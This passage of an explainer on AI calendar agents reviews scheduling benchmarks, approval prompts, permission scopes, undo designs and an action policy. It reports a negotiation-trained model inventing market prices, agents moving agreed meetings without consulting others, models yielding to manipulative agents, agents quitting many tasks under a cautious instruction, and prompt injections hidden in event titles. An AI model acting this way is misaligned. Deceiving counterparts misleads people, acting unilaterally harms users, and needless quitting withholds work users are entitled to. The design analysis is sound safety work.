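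In one clash, a PhD student has five events on the same afternoon: a planning meeting with the head of the lab, a check of the imaging equipment, work on a data script, a reading group and a CV workshop. The right answer is the equipment check, because badly calibrated equipment could ruin the upcoming experiments. An agent that ranked events by the guests' seniority would probably choose the planning meeting.

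These are the results with five events per clash. The last column compares the error rate in the last quarter of the year with the rate in the first quarter.

| Model or method | Wrong decisions | Change in error rate over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 9% lower |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 35% | 16% lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 9% lower |
| ReAct | 39% | 1% lower |
| ReAct with memory | 40% | 16% higher |
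| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 3% higher |
| Random choice | 80% | |

At GPT-5's rate, an agent would get about 36 of the 104 clashes wrong. Each time, it would accept an event the person would have skipped and decline the one they wanted to attend. The organiser of the declined meeting may then go ahead without them.

The models barely improved over the year, and longer histories didn't reliably help. The ReAct results are weak evidence about real ReAct agents, though, because the models made each decision in a single reply. They wrote their reasoning in a set format before answering, but had no tools or observations.

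Some errors occurred because models misjudged how easily people can reschedule events. When a doctor's appointment clashed with a meeting about a technical fault, GPT-5 chose the appointment, but Qwen3-32B chose the meeting, partly because it treated medical visits as easy to reschedule.

### PEARL's preference memory

An agent that learns from a list of old decisions has to rediscover the same pattern at every clash. PEARL, the training method that Li and colleagues propose, adds an external memory called the Strategy Hub, which holds up to ten short statements in ordinary language, such as "Client calls come before internal reviews, except in the week of a deadline." At each clash, the model can read and rewrite the list before deciding, and the list carries over to the next clash.

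PEARL trains the model with reinforcement learning and gives a reward after every decision instead of one reward for the whole year. The reward has four parts, for a valid format, the right choice, a good ranking of the events and use of the memory. With five events, the model earns the full ranking reward if it puts the right event first, 0.75 if it puts it second, and nothing if it puts it last. The weights of the last two parts change from one decision to the next:

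```
ranking weight = 0.5 × t / N
memory weight  = 0.5 × (1 − t / N)
```

Here t is the number of the current decision and N is the total, which was 20 in training. At the fifth decision, the ranking has a weight of 0.125 and the memory 0.375, and by the fifteenth these weights have swapped. The model therefore gets more reward for recording preferences at the start, when it knows little about the person, and more for applying them later. The memory reward doesn't depend on whether a note is correct, so only the rewards for later decisions discourage incorrect notes.

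Li and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Without training, it made the wrong choice in 45% of clashes, or 41% when it had the memory. Ordinary training on correct decisions, without the memory, reduced the error rate to 27%. PEARL reduced it to 12%, 55% below the next best method. PEARL differed from that method in both its memory and its training, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

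PEARL's error rate also fell by 76% between the first and last quarters of the year, so the model seems to have learned about each person. But a program generated both the preferences and the training data from weighted rules for each job, such as giving priority to deadlines, so the model may have learned what kinds of rules to expect. Real people are less regular, and Li and colleagues mention that their rules leave out tiredness, stress and relations between colleagues.

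The benchmark also reveals the right answer after every clash, but Dana would probably correct only the mistakes Dana noticed. If the agent took silence as approval, it could record a wrong preference and apply it every week.

### Five agents with private calendars

When several people have agents, each agent has access only to its own user's calendar and priorities. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents schedule meetings under these conditions. Each game has five agents, 16 time slots and five meetings. The meetings arrive one at a time, and each involves three of the agents. A slot may be free or contain a movable errand, an earlier meeting, or something fixed.

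For each meeting, the agents first exchange messages. An agent outside the meeting can join in if another agent contacts it, for example to help move an earlier meeting. Each participant then separately writes the new meeting to its own calendar. The meeting counts as placed only if all three participants choose the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across its participants' calendars.

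In half of the 90 tasks, every move carries a penalty of 1. In the other half, the penalty for moving an errand is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how disruptive the move is. The agents were shown these penalties as 1, 10 and 100, because in early trials models often treated 1, 2 and 3 as nearly the same.

#### Excess cost and fairness

A simplified example with three people and four slots shows how the scoring works. The numbers are what each person would have to pay, in disruption, to free the slot:

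| Slot | Dana | Sam | Priya | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Fixed | 0 | Impossible |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The best choice is slot 2. If the agents settle on slot 4, the excess cost is 3 for Dana's agent and 1 for Priya's. Sam's cost is 1 lower than at slot 2, which the measure counts as an excess of 0.

The fairness measure counts Sam's reduced burden as a negative number. Compared with the least burdensome plan, the differences are +3 for Dana, −1 for Sam and +1 for Priya, with an average of 1. Dana and Sam are each 2 away from that average, and Priya is at it. Larger distances mean the extra burden is shared less evenly. However, because the measure only compares against the least burdensome plan, it wouldn't register any unfairness if that plan always made Sam move things.

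#### Privacy loss

To agree on a slot, agents have to reveal something about their users' calendars. Zou and colleagues measure how much one agent learns about another's:

```
privacy loss = sum over all slots of |belief that the slot is occupied − 0.5|
```

Before any messages, the observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to each slot being occupied. Suppose Dana's agent becomes certain about two of Sam's slots and 80% sure that a third is occupied. The privacy loss is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3. Learning that Sam is free counts as much as learning that Sam is busy, since either fact reveals something about Sam's day.

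This formula works directly for protocols in which every message has a fixed meaning. For language models, Zou and colleagues asked each agent after every round how far its beliefs had moved, on a scale from −3 to 3. They counted the largest movement toward the truth as one slot and any movement away from it as zero, then subtracted an allowance of five slots per game. Learning a slot with certainty can therefore add 1 to a model's score but only 0.5 to a protocol's, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

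The models' scores probably understate how much the messages revealed. Acting as an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro found about two and a half times as much accurate information about other people's calendars in the same messages, before the allowance. None of the agents in the main tests revealed why their users were busy.

### Results from CalBench

When all moves cost the same, the seven models placed between 77% and 93% of their meetings. These are the results when costs varied:

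| Model | Meetings placed | Excess cost | Messages per meeting | Unfairness | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 3.24 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 3.50 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 3.40 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 3.76 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 3.56 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 3.20 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
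| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 3.44 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

Llama's low excess cost makes it look slightly better than it was, because the measure covers only the meetings that agents placed. Among agents that placed all their meetings, 26.3% still caused unnecessary disruption.

Models that sent more messages didn't consistently produce better schedules. GPT-5.4 Mini sent slightly more messages than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its schedules had almost four times the excess cost. In an earlier series of CalBench games, about 18% of 36,858 messages were short confirmations, which carry little information because they neither offer a new slot nor mention a cost. Difficult games may both need more messages and lead to worse schedules, so these figures don't show that agents would do better by sending fewer messages.

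The content of the messages seems to matter more. GPT-5.4 Mini offered slots about as often as the other models, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues checked, compared with 29.2% for the others. The other agents therefore had little reason to avoid slots that were inconvenient for its user. In the example above, Dana's agent would say "slot 4 works for me" without adding that Dana would have to move something important. Excess cost counts each agent's own burden, so much of the harm from omitting this information fell on GPT-5.4 Mini's own users.

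Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its calendars and had the fairest results, so protecting privacy doesn't have to make a schedule unfair. An agent can say that a slot would be difficult without giving the reason or listing the rest of the day. GPT-5.4 Mini apparently didn't tell the other agents when a slot would be difficult, which was the one fact they needed.

In the same earlier series, Zou and colleagues also found 74 cases in which an agent moved a previously agreed meeting without arranging the change with the other participants. One such move made three rounds in a row fail.

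### Protocols without language

Zou and colleagues ran the same tasks with simple programs that exchange fixed types of message. In IMAP, one participant asks the others what every slot would cost them. It adds up the answers, picks the cheapest slot that works for everyone and announces it. With the numbers in the table of slots, IMAP would choose slot 2 at once. The other protocols disclose different amounts:

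| Protocol | What participants send | Meetings placed, equal costs | Meetings placed, varied costs | Excess cost, varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 100% | 100% | 0.32 |
| DSM, broad offers | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 100% | 99.1% | 0.46 |
| SD-MAP | Yes or no to one slot at a time | 62.2% | 63.1% | 3.64 |
| DSM, narrow offers | Scores for up to two slots at a time | 45.8% | 48.9% | 2.08 |

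IMAP scheduled every meeting with two messages each, fewer than any of the models sent. Its schedules were not perfect, because it plans one meeting at a time and never moves an earlier one to make room.

The comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because their instructions prohibited them from sharing their full costs, while IMAP sends all of them. The models could give only general descriptions, such as calling a slot difficult. They did fairly well under this restriction, since the two protocols that disclosed least placed far fewer meetings than any model did. Privacy was measured on different scales, so it remains unclear whether the models protected their users' privacy better than IMAP did.

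IMAP also relies on agents reporting their costs honestly. If Sam's agent falsely reported a cost of 5 for slots 1 and 2, the totals for those slots would rise to 6 and 5, and IMAP would choose slot 4. Sam's cost would then be zero, while Dana's and Priya's would total 4. CalBench assumes that agents report truthfully, so it doesn't measure how often they would misreport costs or how well the others would cope.

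### When the other agent wants a different time

The agents in CalBench share the goal of finding a slot with little disruption, whereas Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) gives the two sides opposite preferences. An assistant receives a meeting request from another person's agent. It is also given a value between 0 and 1 for each slot, showing how much its user likes that time, and the requesting agent's values are the reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the first request always conflicts with something on the user's calendar.

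The main measure, called outcome optimality, places the agreed slot between the user's worst and best options:

```
outcome = (value of agreed slot − lowest value available)
          / (highest value available − lowest value available)
```

Suppose Dana values the three common slots at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Agreeing to the second gives (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.57, and agreeing to the third gives 0.

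An agent can also get a good slot just because the other side happens to offer it. A second measure, due diligence, therefore compares each of the agent's steps with those of a simple reference program. That program gathers information before acting, proposes its user's best slot first and concedes only after the better options have failed.

Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models almost always booked a meeting, but often at a time that suited the other side better. In one run, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked its user. Instructions to consult every source and argue for the user raised GPT-5.4's calendar score by 0.21 but hardly helped GPT-4.1. Most of the models seldom refused to deal with agents that tried to manipulate them, and got worse times when they went along.

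Two calendar findings from Microsoft Research are hard to reconcile. Outcomes averaged below 0.5, yet Gemini 3 Flash combined an outcome of at least 0.5 with a careful process in 90% of tasks. That would put its average at 0.45 or higher, so both findings could be true only if nearly all of its outcomes were close to 0.5, or if the findings refer to different instructions.

#### Newer models and training

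*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, tests newer models on an adapted version of the task. It reports calendar scores of 0.673 for GPT-4.1, 0.573 for GPT-5.1, 0.643 for GPT-5.2 and 0.702 for GPT-5.5. The newest model scored highest, but only slightly above the oldest. These scores aren't comparable with the original ones, and they don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

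Hua and colleagues also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to negotiate. Reinforcement learning on the calendar task raised its score from 0.301 to 0.540. When they trained it on the calendar task and then on five bargaining games, its calendar score reached 0.742, higher than GPT-5.5's.

To see what had changed, they compared the calendar-trained model with one trained only on a buying and selling game:

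| Result | Before calendar training | After calendar training |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting booked | 92% | 74% |
| User's best slot | 16% | 38% |
| Outcome worth nothing to the user | 63% | 35% |

A negotiation that ends without a meeting also scores zero. Before training, 8% of negotiations ended that way, so about 55% produced a meeting at a time worth nothing to the user. After training, 26% ended without a meeting and about 9% produced one at a worthless time. The model had mostly learned to refuse bad times. Whether that is an improvement depends on the meeting, because Dana might accept an inconvenient hour to see an important client.

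Training a model to win negotiations can also teach it to be dishonest. In a game about second-hand goods, the trained model supported its offers with market prices it made up. A calendar agent with similar training might tell Sam's agent that Dana is busy when Dana just prefers another time.

The scoring encourages hard bargaining. Since the two sides have opposite preferences, a perfect score for Dana always means the worst available time for Sam. People who work together usually care somewhat about each other's convenience. Microsoft Research acknowledges that compromise is sometimes right and that pushing too hard could damage a valuable relationship.

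### What language adds to a fixed protocol

If a program like IMAP can place every meeting, agents may not need to negotiate in ordinary language. But IMAP starts with a number for every slot, and people's calendars don't contain these numbers. Someone has to decide, for example, that moving the dentist carries a penalty of 3 and moving a coffee a penalty of 1. A language model can estimate these penalties from event titles, past choices and what Dana has said, but the error rates in CalConflictBench suggest that it will often be wrong.

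A protocol also works only if everyone's software uses it. Sam may have no agent and reply, "Tuesday is bad, but I could do twenty minutes before lunch." A language model can turn this into a constraint, and it can suggest changes that IMAP has no message for, such as a shorter meeting. Some constraints never appear on a calendar, so an agent has to ask about them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes 108 scheduling scenarios in which one agent serves all the participants, some of whom have constraints they don't mention at first.

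Once the constraints are clear, free conversation is a poor way to find the slot. Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, gave five agents private calendars and asked them to agree on a common 20-minute slot. In the first condition, the agents simply talked. In the second, each also had a structured memory of its availability and of the slots that the group had proposed or rejected. The third added fixed phases, in which the agents first searched broadly, then proposed candidates and finally voted. These are the percentages of groups that found a slot that worked for everyone:

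| Model | Conversation only | With memory | With memory and fixed phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5 | 40 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5 | 38 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 2 | 42 |

These are small or older models, and stronger ones would probably do better in free conversation, but every model improved with each addition. Chu and colleagues didn't test fixed phases without the memory, so the phases might help less on their own.

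The model could therefore leave the final calculation to a program, as with dates and clock times. The program would need costs only for the few slots under discussion, which would reveal less than IMAP does. Dana's agent could then create a single event and invite Sam, so that two agents don't have to write the same time separately. That would avoid one way meetings failed in CalBench, where each participant had to make its own entry.

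## Confirmation, permissions and undo

Before Dana's agent sends Sam anything, the program that runs the agent can ask Dana to approve the change or check the tool call automatically. The program can also be set up without permission to make the change. After the change is made, the program can only try to reverse it.

### What a request for approval should contain

Suppose the agent is about to move tomorrow's call to Wednesday 28 October, as Dana asked. A program could show Dana the call as the model wrote it:

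```
Allow update_event?
eventId:    k3v9_20261020T130000Z
startTime:  2026-10-28T09:00:00
[Allow]  [Deny]
```

Dana can't tell from this which Sam is involved, what time it will be in London, or whether anyone will get an email. A useful request answers those questions:

```
Move one call with Sam Patel (sam.patel@example.com)?
From:    Tuesday 20 October, 9:00 New York, 14:00 London
To:      Wednesday 28 October, 9:00 New York, 13:00 London
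Series:  stays as it is, including the call on Tuesday 27 October
Sam:     free at that time when checked at 10:41, will get an email
Undo:    the call can move back, but the email can't be recalled
[Move it]  [Edit]  [Don't move it]
Nothing changes until you answer.
```

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several features for confirmation requests, including a plain summary, an indication of how reversible the action is, a way to edit it, and a pause if the user doesn't respond. The program should build the confirmation text from the stored event and the actual tool call. If the model writes the text, it may describe a meeting with the Sam the user meant while the call contains the identifier of a meeting with a different Sam.

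*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. The call on 27 October, for example, appears nowhere in the tool call that changes the calendar. The paper also cites evidence that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs, so the program should save the approved tool call and send exactly that.

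### How carefully people read approvals

A clear request helps only if Dana reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop may reflect differences between people, since each tester saw only one such command and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

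Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. The comparison favours the check somewhat, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands. Dana would probably recognise a wrong meeting more easily than many testers recognised a bad command, but may still stop reading the prompts after the first fifty.

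Users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be wrong more often. Either way, asking once about Dana's whole task takes less attention than asking separately about the move and the email.

Poor approval prompts can also lead people to turn approvals off. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do.

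A company can test whether people check an agent's proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and occasionally planting a wrong proposal that the program blocks even if the reviewer approves it. A calendar product could propose moving a meeting with the wrong Sam and count how many users notice.

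### Deciding when to ask

An agent that asks for approval less often takes up less of the user's attention but lets more harmful actions through. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, measured this by applying different approval rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two benchmarks of simulated office and customer-service work. In 29 runs where a prompt injection succeeded, they could identify the action that served the attacker.

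| When the program asks | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attackers' actions that triggered a request |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Before actions that are hard to reverse, or that could send out data the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule caught 11 more attacks than asking before every write, with only nine more confirmation requests. It caught those 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data through the web address. The replay can't show whether a user would have rejected the actions.

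Current products draw the line in different places:

- Google introduced a preview card for Gemini in its office apps in September. According to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), users can edit the details before Gemini sends an email or schedules a meeting.
- ChatGPT has an option to approve only low-risk actions automatically. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an invitation among the actions that may need more review.
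- In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published safety figures come from coding, so they don't show how well the check recognises a bad calendar change.
- Cassidy, a company that makes workplace agents, lets its agents read Google calendars by default but disables creating, changing and deleting events until someone turns them on.

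Some tasks run when nobody is there to approve them. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may not be able to stop an unintended action.

### Cheap checks before an action

Ordinary code can reject some bad tool calls without a person having to check them. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and edits to program files.

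The first test had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, split equally among four kinds of error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, and two kinds of invalid option. The checker looked up the program, tested the syntax and compared each option with the program's help text.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program and syntax only | 50.0% | 0% |
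| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, but skipping one ambiguous type of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks caught every error they were designed for. Their 50% rate reflects the benchmark's equal mix of errors and would differ for an agent that mostly gets options wrong. Every false alarm occurred because the checker failed to find a real option in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests that the exact checks should block a command and the uncertain one should only warn.

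The second test checked whether 640 edits still reached the right place after the file had changed slightly. Edits that used line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files when the lines shifted by one. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed with an error instead, as long as the program required a single exact match. A stricter tool that rejected uncertain matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for looser matching.

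Althoubi didn't test calendars, and almost all the errors were artificial. The 51 real commands and edits from a Claude model were all valid. The percentages therefore say little about calendar agents, but the lesson about line numbers does carry over. An event identifier also points to a place without describing what should be there. A calendar tool could require the model to describe the event as well:

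```
update_event(
  eventId = "k3v9_20261020T130000Z",
  expect  = {start: 20 October 9:00 New York,
             guest: sam.patel@example.com},
  start   = 28 October 9:00 New York)
```

If the model drops the end of the identifier, the program finds a series that began in January and refuses the call. A conditional update wouldn't catch this mistake, because it checks only whether the event has changed since the agent read it.

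Other exact checks could confirm that the event ends after it starts and that the time zone exists. A clash with another meeting should produce only a warning, since people sometimes overlap meetings on purpose. None of these checks can detect that Dana meant a different Sam if the model has consistently described the wrong one.

### Letting the agent stop

An agent may also recognise that it doesn't know enough to continue. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks in which a harmless request left out something important. In one, the user wants to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it isn't clear which Alice Smith they mean. A language model simulated the tools, and another graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

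Telling the agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. A firmer instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. It required them to quit if they needed more information to act safely or couldn't rule out bad consequences. These are some of the results with the firmer instruction:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
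| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average across all models, but the change varied between them. It fell by an average of about 0.10 for the six commercial models and rose slightly for the open ones, which seldom quit. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because its helpfulness was already low, which suggests that it mostly quit tasks it would have handled badly.

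Every task was risky by design, so the study doesn't show how often agents would abandon clear and safe requests. Almost any change to a meeting with guests could have some bad consequence, so a calendar agent that took the instruction literally might rarely finish anything. It would do better to stop and ask Dana a specific question before its first write, so that it doesn't leave a move half-finished.

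### What the agent has permission to do

Permissions limit what the agent can do, even when the model is wrong and nobody is watching. When Dana connects an agent to a calendar, the calendar service grants the agent one or more scopes, which define what its access token allows. Google's *CalendarScopes* lists 17 scopes. The table compares the main options for Dana's request.

| Access | What the agent can do | What can still go wrong |
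|---|---|---|
| Free/busy only (`calendar.events.freebusy`) | Suggest times when both are free | It suggests a bad time |
| Read events (`calendar.events.readonly`) | Find the call and see that it repeats | It reads strangers' text and private details |
| A separate calendar (`calendar.app.created`) | Put a proposed call on a calendar that it created | It clutters that calendar, and may still be able to invite guests from it |
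| Drafts or tentative holds (no matching scope) | Prepare the change for Dana to send | The token allows real changes, so a fault in the program can let one through |
| Write to events (`calendar.events`) | Move the call and notify Sam | It changes any event Dana can edit, including on shared calendars |

A slightly narrower write scope, `calendar.events.owned`, covers only calendars Dana owns. The broadest scope, `calendar`, also lets an app share calendars and delete them permanently. Every listed scope that lets an app create events also lets it delete them.

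A cautious product could combine the free/busy scope with the separate calendar. Its agent could find and propose a time without being able to read a stranger's invitation or change an existing meeting. But it couldn't find "my Tuesday call", so Dana would have to give the details. A separate calendar has another disadvantage in Outlook, which tracks replies only to invitations sent from a user's main calendar, according to *Calendars.ReadBasic*, a reference page on Microsoft's permissions.

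The permission that page describes hides the body and attachments of events but still shows their titles, where the researchers who attacked Gemini put most of their hidden instructions. Cronofy, a scheduling service, uses this permission to get free/busy data from Microsoft calendars. Google's free/busy scopes are safer because they don't show titles.

Products often hold more permission than they use. Cronofy requests full access to Google calendars so it can create new calendars, and says it has no code for deleting them. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT requests `calendar.events`, which allows it to change events. If a user chooses "Allow read actions", OpenAI's software has to block unapproved changes, because Google would accept them.

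A company can also give the agent its own account. Anthropic recommends this for connections shared by a team, because a new account has no access to anyone's calendar until someone shares one with it. Dana could then give the agent free/busy access to one calendar and write access to another.

While it waits for approval, the agent could place a tentative hold on Dana's calendar for Wednesday at 9:00, without guests. Software that ignores tentative events may still book over the hold, as Copilot's automatic rescheduling can.

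### Undoing a write

The usual design for undo comes from databases and is called a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent. If moving Dana's call takes two writes and an email, the plan might be:

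| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Create the call on 28 October | Delete it |
| Delete the call on 20 October | Recreate it from a saved copy |
| Email Sam | None, only a correction |

The program sends the email last because it can't unsend it. If the deletion fails permanently, the program deletes the new call and doesn't send the email. The calendar service may already have sent Sam an invitation and a cancellation, though.

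Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. The program must have a full record of the earlier state, it must have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Most shared calendar writes fail the last condition as soon as a guest gets a notification:

| Write | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Add a private event | Delete it | Usually nothing |
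| Invite Sam | Cancel the meeting | Sam has seen the title and description |
| Move the call | Restore the old time | Sam may have filled the old slot |
| Decline an invitation | Accept it | The organiser may have changed the meeting |
| Edit a series | Restore the old rule and every exception | Guests may get another round of updates |
| Share a calendar | Withdraw access | The other person may have copied the details |

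Restoring everything can also destroy later work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, the later edit disappeared in all eight cases. A program that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file alone. A calendar log should therefore record the old and new value of each field, and the program can apply a similar rule:

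```
if every field the agent changed still has the agent's value:
    restore only those fields
else:
    change nothing and ask Dana
```

As with conditional updates, a later change to the guest list wouldn't block the undo of a move, but a new date would.

Research on undo mostly concerns the agent's own state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 included a way to roll anything back, and even fewer could reverse effects on outside systems. *ChronoMem* (2026) can return an agent's long-term memory to an earlier version but doesn't try to reverse changes in other services. Rolling a calendar agent's memory back to before it invited Sam would leave the invitation in place, but the agent would have no record of it and might send another.

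Delaying an action's effect is often easier than reversing it. In the blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes turning emails into drafts and new meetings into tentative events, then letting a person review them in batches. Miclchen roughly estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions would take two to five minutes. An agent that isn't told about the delay may act as if the invitee already had the invitation, for example by sending a follow-up about it.

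### A worked policy

The policy below assigns each common action one of four rules. It follows the order in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), where the program first applies rules that forbid an action, then rules that allow one, and asks about everything else. "Refuse" means that the agent can't take the action even with approval in the chat, though Dana can still do it by hand.

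| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check availability or search events | Do | Nothing changes |
| Resend a failed request with its original identifier | Do | The service can recognise the repeat |
| Add, move or delete the agent's own private holds | Do and report | Nobody else is affected, and the log can restore them |
| Follow a standing rule, such as accepting a manager's meetings when Dana is free | Do and report | Dana approved the rule and can correct a bad result |
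| Invite people or move a call with guests | Ask | Guests see the change and may act on it |
| Decline or cancel a meeting | Ask | The organiser or guests may make other plans |
| Change a whole series | Ask, and show how many calls it affects | A mistake repeats every week |
| Change many events at once | Ask, with a full list and a stop button that doesn't depend on the model | An agent may ignore a message telling it to stop |
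| Undo a change that guests have seen | Ask | They will get another notification |
| Share a calendar or delete it permanently | Refuse | It is rare, and others may copy what they see |
| Make a change that only an invitation's text requests | Refuse | Dana didn't ask for it |
| Change an event that no longer matches the approved request | Refuse, then ask again | Dana approved something else |

The program can enforce some of these rules more firmly than others. An agent with only the `calendar.events` scope can't share or delete a calendar, whatever the model writes. The rule about invitations is harder to enforce, because the program has to know where a request came from. A fixed plan like CaMeL's can provide this information, but it makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

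For Dana's request, the policy lets the agent search and check Sam's availability without asking for approval. Once Dana chooses Wednesday, the program asks for one approval that covers both the move and the text of the email. If a last check shows that Sam is no longer free or that the event has changed, the program sends nothing and goes back to Dana.
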